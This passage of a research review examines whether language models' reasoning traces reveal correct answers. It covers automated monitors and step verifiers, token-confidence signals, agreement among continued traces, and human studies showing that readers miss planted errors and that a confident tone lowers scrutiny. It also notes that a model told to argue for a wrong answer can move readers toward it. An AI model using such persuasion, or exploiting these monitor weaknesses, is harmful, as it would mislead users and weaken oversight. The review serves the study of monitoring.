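Some direct evidence suggests that a careful-looking summary is a poor predictor of correctness. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-5.5 returned at low and high reasoning effort on a task that required references. It identified eleven features of the summaries, including attention to bibliographic accuracy and concern about whether references were authentic. Several were stronger at high effort, but the strength of the features had no consistent relationship with whether the references were verifiable.

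Longer summaries also tended to have more features. Among high-effort summaries, the median was two features in those of 51 to 100 tokens and eight in the longest. A summary may therefore not mention checking the references simply because it is short.

### Scoring each step

Most monitors give one verdict on the whole trace. A step verifier, or process reward model, instead scores each step, usually between 0 and 1, and a formula combines these scores into one for the trace. Developers can train step verifiers on human labels for individual steps. Yeadon and colleagues credit Lightman and colleagues (2024) with showing that such labels are a stronger training signal than labels for the final answer alone.

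The choice of formula matters more than one might expect. The table compares three common ones on two invented traces.

| Trace | Step scores | Average | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, one of them doubtful | 0.98, 0.97, 0.30, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Sixty steps, all probably sound | 0.97 each | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

Averaging the step scores nearly hides the doubtful step. Using the lowest score suits an argument that is only as good as its weakest step, but it would also give a low score to a trace whose error the model corrected two lines later. Multiplying the scores treats them as independent probabilities that each step is sound, and so ranks the long trace below the one with an obvious problem. This ranking would be right if the scores were accurate and the steps independent, because sixty small risks add up. In practice, a verifier's slightly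 lowered scores for sixty routine steps often share a cause, so multiplying them rates long traces too low.

Yeadon and colleagues tested a simple version of step-by-step reading. They showed their monitors each trace one step at a time, with later steps hidden, and counted the trace as flawed if the monitor flagged any step. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and the monitors identified the faulty step in 20% of flawed traces, down from 26%.

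False alarms accumulated over the steps of a trace, especially for the weaker monitors. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the sound traces. For an 11-step trace, that means objecting to roughly 15% of sound steps, if its objections are independent. Fable 5 flagged only 3% of the sound traces, or about 0.3% per step. At that rate it would still flag nearly half of sound traces with 200 steps, and raw traces can be that long.

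Yeadon and colleagues used general-purpose models as monitors, so their experiment did not test verifiers trained for the job. Mang and colleagues did try a trained step-scoring model in mathematics, and it was also poor at finding flaws behind correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues also changed several things at once, so the lower scores may come from hiding the conclusion, from asking many times, or from both.

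Some researchers score a reasoning step by stopping the trace there, letting the model finish it many times, and recording how often it reaches the reference answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, call this share the value of the step. They treat the value as high when at least 32 of 50 attempts succeed, which is enough to be confident that the model is more likely than not to succeed from that point.

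A false step can have a high value if the model usually corrects it later. The model that wrongly gave a Choi rank as one, and then calculated it properly, might have corrected itself nearly every time. Such labels should therefore predict correct answers better than they identify valid reasoning. They also require the reference answer, which a user doesn't have.

Tracking the value along a trace can show what a single verdict misses. In some traces, one step accounts for most of the change in value. In others, the value is high at some point but low at the end, which means the model was probably heading toward the correct answer before it went wrong. Du and colleagues compared each step's measured importance, meaning how much it changed the value, with its importance as judged from the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* concludes that the text only partly reveals a step's measured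 importance.

### Confidence while the model writes

Other signals are based on the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens as it writes, not on the argument. The model's confidence is high when one token has nearly all the probability.

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, measured this at position *i* with

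*c*ᵢ = −(1/*k*) Σ log *P*ᵢ(*j*),

where *P*ᵢ(*j*) is the probability of the *j*-th likeliest token and the sum runs over the *k* = 20 likeliest. The formula looks backwards at first, since a high probability makes its own term small. But when one token takes almost everything, the others become very improbable and their terms large. With only two candidates, an even split gives 0.69 and a split of 98% to 2% gives 1.97.

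Liu and colleagues took 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH, and science and mathematics subjects from MMLU. They generated 128 traces per question with a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that has 1.5 billion parameters. They then trained a small network to predict whether the answer was correct, using only the confidence values and not the question, the text or the answer. On questions it had not seen, the network separated correct from incorrect traces better than a simple average of confidence near the end of the trace. The last part of the trace was generally the most informative, even when they compared stretches of equal length.

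The network did much worse on ReClor, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about logical arguments. Its AUC was only modestly above 0.5 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but rose substantially with a 7-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues point out that on these questions a coherent trace can easily end in a wrong option that resembles the right one.

Pooling questions probably makes the signal look stronger than it would be for choosing between two answers to one question. No question appeared in both training and testing, but the network could still learn to associate unsteady confidence with hard questions. That association can't help in choosing among answers to the same question, and when Liu and colleagues used the network's scores to weight a vote among the 128 answers to each question, the gains over an unweighted vote were tiny.

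| Benchmark | Unweighted vote | Vote weighted by the network | Approximate gain, out of 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.3% | 94.1% | 2 |
| MATH | 94.7% | 94.9% | 1 |
| MMLU subjects | 81.7% | 82.4% | 2 |

The first two votes were already above 93%, which left little room for improvement, so this is not strong evidence against the signal. More worryingly, the cruder rule of keeping only the most confident tenth of the traces lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects to between 73% and 75%, depending on the measure of confidence. Liu and colleagues attribute this to having too few votes left. But about 13 votes remained, and a drop of seven or eight points may also mean that the most confident traces were wrong on some questions.

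A model's confidence may indicate how good its reasoning is, as well as whether its answer is correct. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that correct answers with low confidence are more likely to be coincidences, so they rate a model's reasoning only on its most confident traces. Models with nearly equal accuracy differed in this score, and models that scored higher on one benchmark tended to do better on others. The score helps in choosing a model, but it doesn't establish whether a particular answer is right.

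In *Landscape of Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tracked the probability the model assigned to each answer option after every step. If an option is *n* tokens long and has probability *p*, its distance from the current state is *p*^(−1/*n*). A two-token option is at distance 2 if its probability is 25%, and at distance 10 if its probability is 1%. The nearest option is the one the model would currently favour.

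In these plots, traces that ended in a wrong answer often converged on it early, in one case after 20% to 40% of the steps, while correct traces tended to reach the right option only near the end. A small classifier trained on the distances improved accuracy for most of the models, prompting methods and datasets that Zhou and colleagues tried. They plotted 50 problems per dataset, mostly using a Llama model that is not a reasoning model, so the timing may differ in long traces.

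### Agreement among continued traces

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, looked at agreement between answers instead of confidence. They split a trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a change of direction, then had the same model continue from the end of each piece to an answer. In one example, the original trace gave the answer 50, but the most common answer among the continuations was 96, which was correct.

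The study measured disagreement among the continuations' answers by entropy, which is zero when all the answers are the same. If nine of ten continuations give 96 and one gives 50, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If five different answers occur twice each, it is 2.32 bits. In every model plotted, average entropy on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 was lower when the original answer was correct. This compares different problems, so difficulty must account for some of the difference.

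Taking the most common answer instead of the original one raised accuracy by up to 13 points on AIME 2024 and 10 points on AIME 2025. Each contest has 30 problems, so these are gains of four and three problems, in the best of seven models. There are two reasons for caution:

- Hammoud and colleagues state that they never saw the common answer go wrong where the original was right. But accuracy fell by 6.7 points for one model and 3.3 for another, which is impossible without such cases.
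- They limited each run to 8,192 new tokens. A continuation from late in a trace gets a fresh allowance, so it may finish a solution that the original run had no room to complete. Part of the improvement could come from the extra writing and not from the vote.

Early agreement seems to predict correct answers in these experiments but wrong ones in the plots by Zhou and colleagues. The type of question may explain the difference. A model that can't solve an AIME problem can produce hundreds of different numbers, so repeated agreement on one of them is unlikely unless something in the problem leads there. On a multiple-choice question with four or five options, the model can favor a plausible wrong option from the start.

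### Signals an ordinary user can obtain

Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Probes can catch some errors that the model makes with high confidence, which no measure of output confidence would flag, but how well they work varies a good deal between models of similar size.

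These methods can't be ranked yet. The AUCs of 0.473 to 0.901 in the physics experiment measure how well monitors detect flawed reasoning on very hard questions, while Liu and colleagues' AUCs measure how well confidence predicts correct answers from a small model, mostly on much easier questions. A fair comparison would apply all the signals to the same traces and report within-question results.

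For most people the choice depends on access anyway.

| Signal | What it requires | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's verdict on the answer and any visible working | The text and a strong second model | Yes | Yes |
| Another model's verdict on the raw trace | The raw trace | Usually not | Yes |
| Agreement among separate answers | Asking the question several times | Yes | Yes |
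| Agreement among continuations of one trace | Stopping and restarting the trace | Usually not | Yes |
| Confidence along the trace | Token probabilities for the trace | Usually not | Yes |
| Probes | Internal activations | No | Yes, with training data |

Zhou and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini because their providers did not make the necessary probabilities publicly available. Someone who runs an open-weight model can compute everything in the table with programming skill and, for the trained methods, a set of questions with known answers.

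A user of a hosted model can still use a strong model from another provider to check the solution. The swapped-answer test suggests that the prompt should not state which answer the user believes or describe the solution as correct, because a monitor that accepts the claim tends to let through the errors that led to it. The choice of monitor also matters, since on the physics traces the best one was highly informative and several others were close to useless.

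Asking the same question several times is easier still, but it reveals only errors that vary between attempts. On the salt-flat question that Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a majority vote would have produced the wrong answer, and a user who asked three times would have had about a one-in-four chance of getting that wrong answer every time.

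## What people do when they judge an answer by its trace

Most people who check an answer by its trace just read the trace, without help from a second model or a program. Reading it may help them tell correct answers from wrong ones, or it may only make them more likely to accept any answer. They accept more correct answers in both cases, so an experiment also has to measure how many wrong answers they accept.

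### Hard exam problems with half the answers wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran such an experiment with high-school graduates recruited online. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four correct and four wrong, and lost 25 cents of a possible $2 bonus for every mistake.

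About 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of about the same size each saw the answers and one of the following: R1's raw trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, an argument for the answer that another DeepSeek model wrote afterwards, or that model's arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Right judgements | d′ |
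|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

The last column, calculated from the acceptance rates, gives d′, which measures how well people told correct answers from wrong ones. People who saw only the answer could barely do so. With the trace, d′ was 0.57, the highest of the five and close to the 0.61 of the fallible reader in the earlier invented example. (The paper's main text gives 53.8% of judgements as right when people saw only the answer, but the acceptance rates imply the 53.1% in its appendix.)

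People who saw the trace also accepted more answers overall, which explains why they accepted as many wrong ones as before. If they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones without changing how readily they accepted answers, they would have accepted about 46% of the wrong ones. The group that saw arguments for and against accepted very close to that share. By these figures, the two groups were almost equally good at telling right from wrong and differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers.

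One of the problems suggests why. R1 had to integrate *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *e*^*x*) from −π/2 to π/2, and it correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The trace derives the symmetry rule it needs and then integrates by parts, so a reader who remembers calculus can check it line by line. The summary skips the integration with the words "After performing the necessary calculations". The argument against the answer lists possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign, but does not identify any in R1's work. A text like this can make readers more cautious even though it gives no evidence about whether the answer is correct.

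### Whether traces persuade regardless of correctness

In Palod and colleagues' results, the trace raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These figures don't support their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Nor do the figures support their claim that only the arguments for and against improve discrimination. The argument for the answer fits the description "persuasive but not informative" a little better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but it raised acceptance of correct ones by 14.

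They also state that traces significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, or 1 − P(correct | accepted). By this definition, false trust was lower for people who saw the trace (41.9%) than for people who saw only the answer (47.3%). It was also below 47.3% in the other three groups. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the answer-only group had the highest rate and attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but the same limits applied to every group.

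The warning behind these claims is still partly justified. Participants who read the trace failed to catch more than half of the wrong answers, and reading it did not visibly help them catch more.

The sample is too small to establish much more than that. Even if every judgement is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the change in d′, which rose from 0.16 to 0.57, runs from about −0.1 to +0.9. The interval for the change in acceptance is +2 to +28 points for correct answers and −14 to +14 points for wrong ones. The true intervals are wider, because each person gave eight judgements and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. So the trace may not have helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, and it may have made them noticeably more or less likely to accept wrong answers.

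The paper's significance tests do not settle the matter, because none compares the trace with no explanation. They compare every group with the one that saw arguments for and against. In one test, people who saw only the answer had significantly lower odds of judging correctly than people who saw both sides (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.53 to 0.97). That interval seems too narrow, because 384 independent judgements would give one from about 0.50 to 1.11, and allowing for repeated judgements by the same people should widen it. The paper's simple comparison of the same two groups is easier to believe. It gives a difference of 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +17.0.

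Studies of other kinds of explanation give the persuasion claim more support. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions. People relied less on incorrect answers when they were given sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations from older AI systems made people more likely to agree with the system, whether or not it was right. Raw traces are longer than these explanations and contain more of the working, which may be why the trace did somewhat better here, though the difference may also be due to chance.

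### What the reader already knows

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer to the problem, might be able to solve it with more time, or could not solve it. Palod and colleagues report the percentage of correct judgements in each category precisely enough to work out how many judgements were made.

| What the participant said | Answer alone | Raw trace | Summary | Argument for | For and against |
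|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80% of 35 | 64% of 11 | 79% of 24 | 77% of 13 | 62% of 13 |
| Might solve it with time | 47% of 97 | 62% of 94 | 52% of 83 | 61% of 105 | 64% of 89 |
| Could not solve it | 47% of 60 | 59% of 95 | 57% of 93 | 51% of 82 | 57% of 90 |

People who thought they knew the answer did well without any explanation, which is unsurprising because they could compare R1's answer with their own. The low figure for those who also read the trace comes from only 11 judgements, too few to suggest that the trace confused them.

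The table also shows that participants claimed to know the answer in 35 of 192 judgements in the answer-only group but only 11 of 200 in the trace group. They made these claims before seeing any explanation, so the trace can't have caused the difference. This imbalance gave the answer-only group an advantage in the overall comparison. On the problems that people did not claim to know, 47% of judgements were right without the trace and 60% with it. The interval for this difference runs from about 3 to 24 points if the judgements are independent.

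This is the study's best evidence that the trace helped, but the comparison was made after the fact, and part of the gap arises because the answer-only group did slightly worse than a coin toss.

Like automated monitors, people may benefit most from a trace when they can check a solution but could not find one themselves. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, cite two earlier findings that suggest this. Fok and Weld argued that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people verify only when it takes little effort.

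A well-written argument can sway even knowledgeable readers. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found 200 answers to commonsense questions, a subject everyone knows well. The ratings shifted when people also saw a language model's arguments for the answer, against it, or both. Such shifts help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones if the arguments favour the correct answers, but a model told to argue for a wrong answer can move readers towards it.

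### Traces that readers found unhelpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People who saw R1's raw trace said yes 56.5% of the time. The figure was higher for three texts that R1 had not written on the way to its answer: the summary (64%), the arguments for and against (72%) and the argument for the answer (83%).

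Yet participants judged answers better after traces they found unhelpful.

| Rating of the trace | Judgements | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 113 | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 55.8% |
| Not helpful | 87 | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 66.7% |

When people found the trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, including 84% of the wrong ones. When they didn't, they accepted 53% of the correct answers and 22% of the wrong ones. Answers they accepted after finding the trace helpful were correct 56% of the time, and answers they rejected after finding it unhelpful were wrong 68% of the time.

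This suggests that a perceived flaw may be stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than perceived soundness is that it is right. We would expect this with readers who miss most errors, because they would probably notice nothing even if the answer were wrong. Suppose a novice judges 100 answers, half of them wrong, and spots the mistake behind 30% of the wrong ones without ever raising a false alarm. All 15 of the novice's rejections are right, but only 50 of the 85 accepted answers (59%) are correct.

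The audits found the opposite pattern for actual soundness, but the traces that look sound to a novice include those whose errors the novice missed.

However, the evidence from this experiment is thin. The difference between 55.8% and 66.7% could be chance, with an interval from −3 to +24 points. Participants may also have called a trace "not helpful" without finding a flaw in it. They answered this question after giving their verdict, so some may have called the trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer, and others may have got lost in it. The pattern also did not appear in the other groups, where judgements were about equally good after helpful and unhelpful summaries (57.0% and 58.3%), and better after helpful arguments for and against than after unhelpful ones (64.0% and 50.9%).

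### Which errors people notice

Asking readers whether a trace contains an error gives a clearer measure than asking whether it helped. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people and 400 moral scenarios, each a picture with a short text. For each scenario, GPT-4 with vision wrote two versions of the reasoning, one leading to the verdict ("acceptable" or "unacceptable") that matched a benchmark's label and one leading to the opposite verdict.

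The researchers left some traces clean and planted a single error in the others. To create an omission, they deleted a sentence the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap. To create a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence to negate its main claim. To create a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was not in the picture or the text. Each participant read one trace, said whether it contained an error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

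| Trace | Reported an error, correct verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Agreement, correct verdict | Agreement, wrong verdict | Trust, both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 | 2.22 |

Across both verdicts, participants noticed 69% of the contradictions, 66% of the hallucinations and 39% of the omissions. Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but they can notice an omission only by working out what should have been there. Park and colleagues add that some participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention. Omissions were also the hardest errors for six models to detect when the researchers tested them on the same traces. By GPT-5.2's count, omissions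 were the most common error in the models' own reasoning too.

Readers may find more omissions if they look for them specifically, though the only evidence comes from models. A model found 31% of the omissions when asked a general question about errors, 79% when the prompt described the types of error, and 90% when asked specifically about omissions. But with the last prompt it also flagged half of the clean traces, compared with a fifth with the other two.

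### Judging the trace by the answer

The participants' reports of errors depended heavily on the verdict. They reported an error in 4% of clean traces with correct verdicts but in 27% of clean traces with wrong ones. Answer leakage affects automated monitors in a similar way, but these participants had no answer key and relied on their own moral views.

Participants also noticed more of the real errors when the verdict was wrong. Detection of contradictions rose by 27 points and detection of omissions by 17, but false alarms on clean traces also rose, by 23 points. Most of the increase in detection could therefore come from a greater readiness to report errors rather than from more careful reading.

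People's agreement ratings also depended more on their own view of the verdict than on the quality of the trace. With clean traces, agreement was 3.3 points higher when the verdict was correct than when it was wrong. A contradiction in the trace lowered agreement with correct verdicts by 1.2 points, but with wrong ones by only 0.1. This shrank the gap to 2.2 points, so the flawed trace made people worse at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones.

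That result follows from the experiment's design. The researchers planted errors equally often in traces with correct and wrong verdicts, so finding an error didn't help readers tell whether the verdict was correct. Errors in naturally produced traces do make a wrong answer more likely, and a reader who has learned this from experience will sensibly lower their agreement when they find one. The experiment shows which errors people notice and how they react, but not whether noticing errors helps them judge answers.

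Park and colleagues see the main danger as people trusting flawed reasoning when they like its conclusion. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), and both were lower among people who reported an error (correlations of −0.29 and −0.45, respectively). On flawed traces, participants who missed the error averaged 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the ratings for clean traces. Those who noticed it averaged 3.30 and 1.99.

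Two explanations fit these figures. People who miss an error may go on trusting the system, or people who dislike a verdict may look harder for errors and report more of them. The higher rate of false alarms on wrong verdicts suggests that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the result, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not establish the cause. "Blind trust" is also a strong term for participants whose average trust was below the midpoint of the scale even for clean traces. The combination that would matter most, a missed error with a high rating for agreement or trust, occurred in 27.5% of the traces with omissions and in 13% to 15% of the others.

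### The effect of a confident tone

The researchers also varied the wording of the traces. Hedged traces used words such as "might" and "perhaps", while confident ones used "definitely" and "it is evident that". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged traces, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, but agreement and trust hardly changed.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. They may be right, but their percentages seem to include the clean traces, in which every reported error is a false alarm. The three rates average about 46%, close to the average for all four kinds of trace (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, real or imagined, without making them worse at recognizing them. Park and colleagues do report that the effect was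 largest for omissions, which supports their interpretation.

Tone can mislead in either case, because the researchers changed only the wording. In naturally produced traces, expressions of doubt do give some indication of whether the answer is correct, and readers would lose that clue if developers trained a model to sound certain.

### Traces that are easy to read

People prefer short, tidy traces. Bhambri and colleagues asked four groups of 25 people to rate the reasoning given with five answers to questions about overlapping periods of employment. Each group saw one kind of text: R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or the two-step traces that a program generated.

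| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Raw trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| How frustrated were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Participants rated the raw traces worst on every measure. Yet these traces were usually the best material for training smaller models, which answered more accurately after training on them than on the program's traces. Bhambri and colleagues infer that a trace's readability has little connection to whether its answer is correct. But they compared models trained on different kinds of text, so the more readable traces from a single model could still be more likely to end in a correct answer. The participants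 also didn't judge the answers, so their ratings measure legibility and effort, not how well people can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Lim and colleagues tested whether the reasoning formats people like are also the ones in which they find errors. Fifty people recruited at a university read GPT-5's solutions to simple problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic. The solutions came in six formats, and some contained a planted error. The table shows the four formats that got the most votes in a final poll.

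| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Found the planted error | Reported an error in a clean trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then filled in | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Participants found the planted error far more often in ordinary step-by-step reasoning than in the plan-first format, although slightly more of them preferred the plan. A plan adds text that readers have to compare with the steps that follow, which may make a wrong number in the middle harder to spot. However, the planted errors differed between formats, so some may have been easier to find.

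The differences in false alarms are much less certain. Each person saw each format only once in this part of the study, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent 2 of 26 clean traces and 5 of 24. Lim and colleagues emphasize that the series of smaller questions, which people considered the best format for critical evaluation, had the most false alarms. It also had the second-highest rate of errors found, so participants had some reason to favor it.

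These readers did far better than the ones who judged the engineering exam. Most of the difference probably comes from the material. GPT-5's solutions averaged about four steps of school arithmetic, which most adults can check, whereas R1's traces contained pages of calculus and chemistry. The tasks also differed, since finding a planted mistake is different from deciding whether an answer is correct.

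### When most answers are correct

In the exam and moral-judgement experiments, half of the answers were wrong. Palod and colleagues chose this proportion because, with a nearly perfect model, people who accept everything would look like good judges. In much ordinary use, though, people ask easy questions, and current models answer most of them correctly.

A reader's doubts are then less likely to be right, as the earlier base-rate example showed. If a model is right 90% of the time and its users accept correct and wrong answers at the same rates as the participants who saw the trace, 83% of the answers they reject will be correct. Those participants rejected wrong answers 1.8 times as often as correct ones, and that ratio would have to exceed nine for a rejected answer to be more likely wrong than right.

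Readers can reach that standard if the trace is easy enough to check. When traces used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, participants in Lim and colleagues' study found the planted error about twelve times as often as they reported an error in a clean trace, although this ratio is based on very few false alarms.

Acceptance rates measured in the laboratory will not carry over unchanged, because people adjust to the system they use. Someone who has checked fifty answers and found two mistakes will rightly become more willing to accept the next one. But they will have seen only two traces that led to a wrong answer, and so had little practice recognizing such traces.

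People may also misjudge how reliable the model is. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' default explanations, according to Palod and colleagues. Park and colleagues cite other work in which wordier explanations raised trust further. A user who believes that a model is right 95% of the time, when it is right 70% of the time on that kind of question, will accept too many answers even if they are good at telling which answers are more likely to be right. A record of how often the model's past answers were right would correct this, whereas getting better at reading traces would not.
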